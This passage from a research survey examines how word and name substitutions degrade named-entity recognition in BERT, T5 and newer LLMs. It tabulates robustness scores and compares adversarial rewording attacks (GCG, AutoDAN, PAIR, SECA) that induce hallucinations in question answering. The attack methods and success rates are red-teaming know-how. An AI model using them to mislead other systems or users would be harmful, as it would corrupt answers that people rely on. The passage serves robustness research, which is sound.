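The second victim was T5, fine-tuned to follow instructions for NER and tested on MultiCoNER, a dataset with 36 fine-grained entity types. Changing at most one word lowered F1 from 47.23 to 37.96, a drop of about a fifth. RockNER lowered it to 36.87 but changed more than twice as many words. Jin and colleagues built their examples on a separate labelling model that used T5's encoder, then tested them on the instruction-tuned T5. Testing each candidate on the instruction-tuned model during the search could have lowered F1 further.

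Training on altered sentences raised F1 under attack by 3.1% for Llama 2 and about 4% on MultiCoNER. The gains for BERT were larger, at 8% and 18% on its two datasets.

### Current models under random variation

Large language models have not made BERT recognisers obsolete. *ProUIE* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to extract information, compares F1 scores on ordinary text from the standard dataset ACE2005. BERT scored 87.3, a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters scored 86.2, and one with 34 billion scored 89.6.

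For altered text, the broadest evidence on newer models comes from Otmakhova and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT, and prompted the larger models without examples from the dataset, to find eight types of name in Wikipedia sentences. No search selected the alterations for their effect on a model, so this is a test of controlled variation and not an adversarial attack. Each kind of change has about 100 sentences. Their score is

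U = (100 / N) × (|m₁ − o₁| + |m₂ − o₂| + … + |m_N − o_N|)

where o is the F1 on an original sentence and m the F1 on its altered version. U counts improvements as well as losses. If F1 falls from 1 to 0.5 on one sentence and rises from 0.5 to 1 on another, U is 50 although the average has not changed.

| Change | BERT | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
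| synonyms and similar replacements | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| old-fashioned words | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| names and cultural terms from other regions | 25.1 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| capital letters | 0.9 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| rewriting in Singapore English | 12.6 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| average of all 17 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |

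On these figures, the newer models are not clearly more stable than BERT when someone replaces a word in the context. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason before they answer, look less stable than the others. Some of this may be noise, because if a model's answers vary from one run to the next, U rises even when the alteration has no effect. GPT-5's U is at least 6.3 for every kind of change, and DeepSeek R1's is at least 8.2, even for a single punctuation mark. Running each model twice on the unaltered sentences would give a baseline.

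The large scores for new names are not a sign of weakness either, since Otmakhova and colleagues report that most of these changes made the names easier to recognise. Similarly, some of the random swaps by Agarwal and colleagues slightly raised BERT's F1. Part of the score may also come from the labels. Annotators agreed least on these sentences (59%), and a difference between the old and new labelling would affect every model alike.

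A low attack score can also be misleading. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on altered sentence pairs, asking whether one sentence follows from the other. They conclude that robustness on familiar datasets comes from shortcuts in the data and reveals more about the dataset than about the model. Similarly, a recogniser could keep labelling "Wilson" as a company after every change of context because it never uses the context.

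The newest recogniser in these tests is GPT-5, from 2025. There appear to be no published tests of word or name substitution on the frontier models of 2026, and no adversarial searches against GPT-5 doing NER. The test of ambiguous surnames comes closest to such a search, but it did not involve searching for names that GPT-5 gets wrong.

### Whether the ordering of sources carries over

On BERT, words from a masked language model lowered F1 more than WordNet synonyms did, and selected names lowered it most. There are reasons to expect a different order on large language models.

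Rare synonyms should be weaker attacks on a model trained on far more text, because words like "gratis" and "tourney" appear many times in its training data. The closest test, which used old-fashioned words, gives this idea little support. BERT's score was lower than both GPT-4o's and its own score for ordinary replacements. However, the test did not select the most harmful rare words, as a search would.

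Masked-model substitutes such as "lessons" could appear stronger against a better recogniser. When a substitute changes the correct label, a better recogniser would more often predict the new label and be marked wrong for it, as in the "guidance" case. The lead of masked-model substitutes over synonyms could therefore grow even if the new recogniser makes fewer real mistakes.

Some attacks would also need changes before anyone could run them on a prompted model. The synonym search by Dirkson and colleagues, for example, needs label scores, which such a model may not return. Without them, the search would have to check whether each substitution changed the list of names, as Walkowiak's attack did, and it could not tell when a substitution almost worked.

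The most direct comparison of sources on newer models comes from question answering. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reword questions about a supplied text until the victim's answer no longer agrees with it. Two of their attacks replace words with BERT's suggestions, and two have a language model rephrase the question. The table summarises 15 combinations of five open models (with 1 to 8 billion parameters) and three datasets:

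| Source | Attack | Average success rate | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | GCG, guided by gradients | 11% | 695 |
| BERT | AutoDAN, repeated synonym replacement | 2% | 233 |
| language model | PAIR, guided by a judge's feedback | 21% | 73 |
| language model | SECA, guided by the victim's scores | 34% | 99 |

SECA had a higher success rate and a lower perplexity than GCG in all 15 combinations. Rephrasing was therefore both more successful and more fluent than word replacement here, as far as perplexity can measure fluency. But the two BERT attacks use the same candidates and filters, and their average success rates differ by a factor of four. That difference must come from the search, which must also account for some of the differences between the other attacks.

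Part of SECA's lead could disappear in NER. An attack counts as successful only if a language model judges that the new question means the same as the old one. (Two people checked 150 examples and agreed with the judge fairly well, with a kappa of 0.64 to 0.68.) This rule removes many of BERT's substitutes, because they often change the meaning. In NER, a substitution such as "expensive" for "free" would still be valid, because the labels stay the same.

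Sharma and colleagues also rephrased questions for models available only through an online service. SECA succeeded on 24% to 70% of questions with GPT-5-mini, most often when the supplied text contradicted common knowledge. They did not test word replacement on these models and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

The order may also change when an attacker trains the source of substitutes for a particular victim. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small part of BERT to propose substitutes that mislead a given classifier. This reduced the classifier's accuracy on sentence pairs to about 2% within 20 queries, but one successful attack replaced a full stop with the letter "g", which left the non-word "peopleg" in the text.
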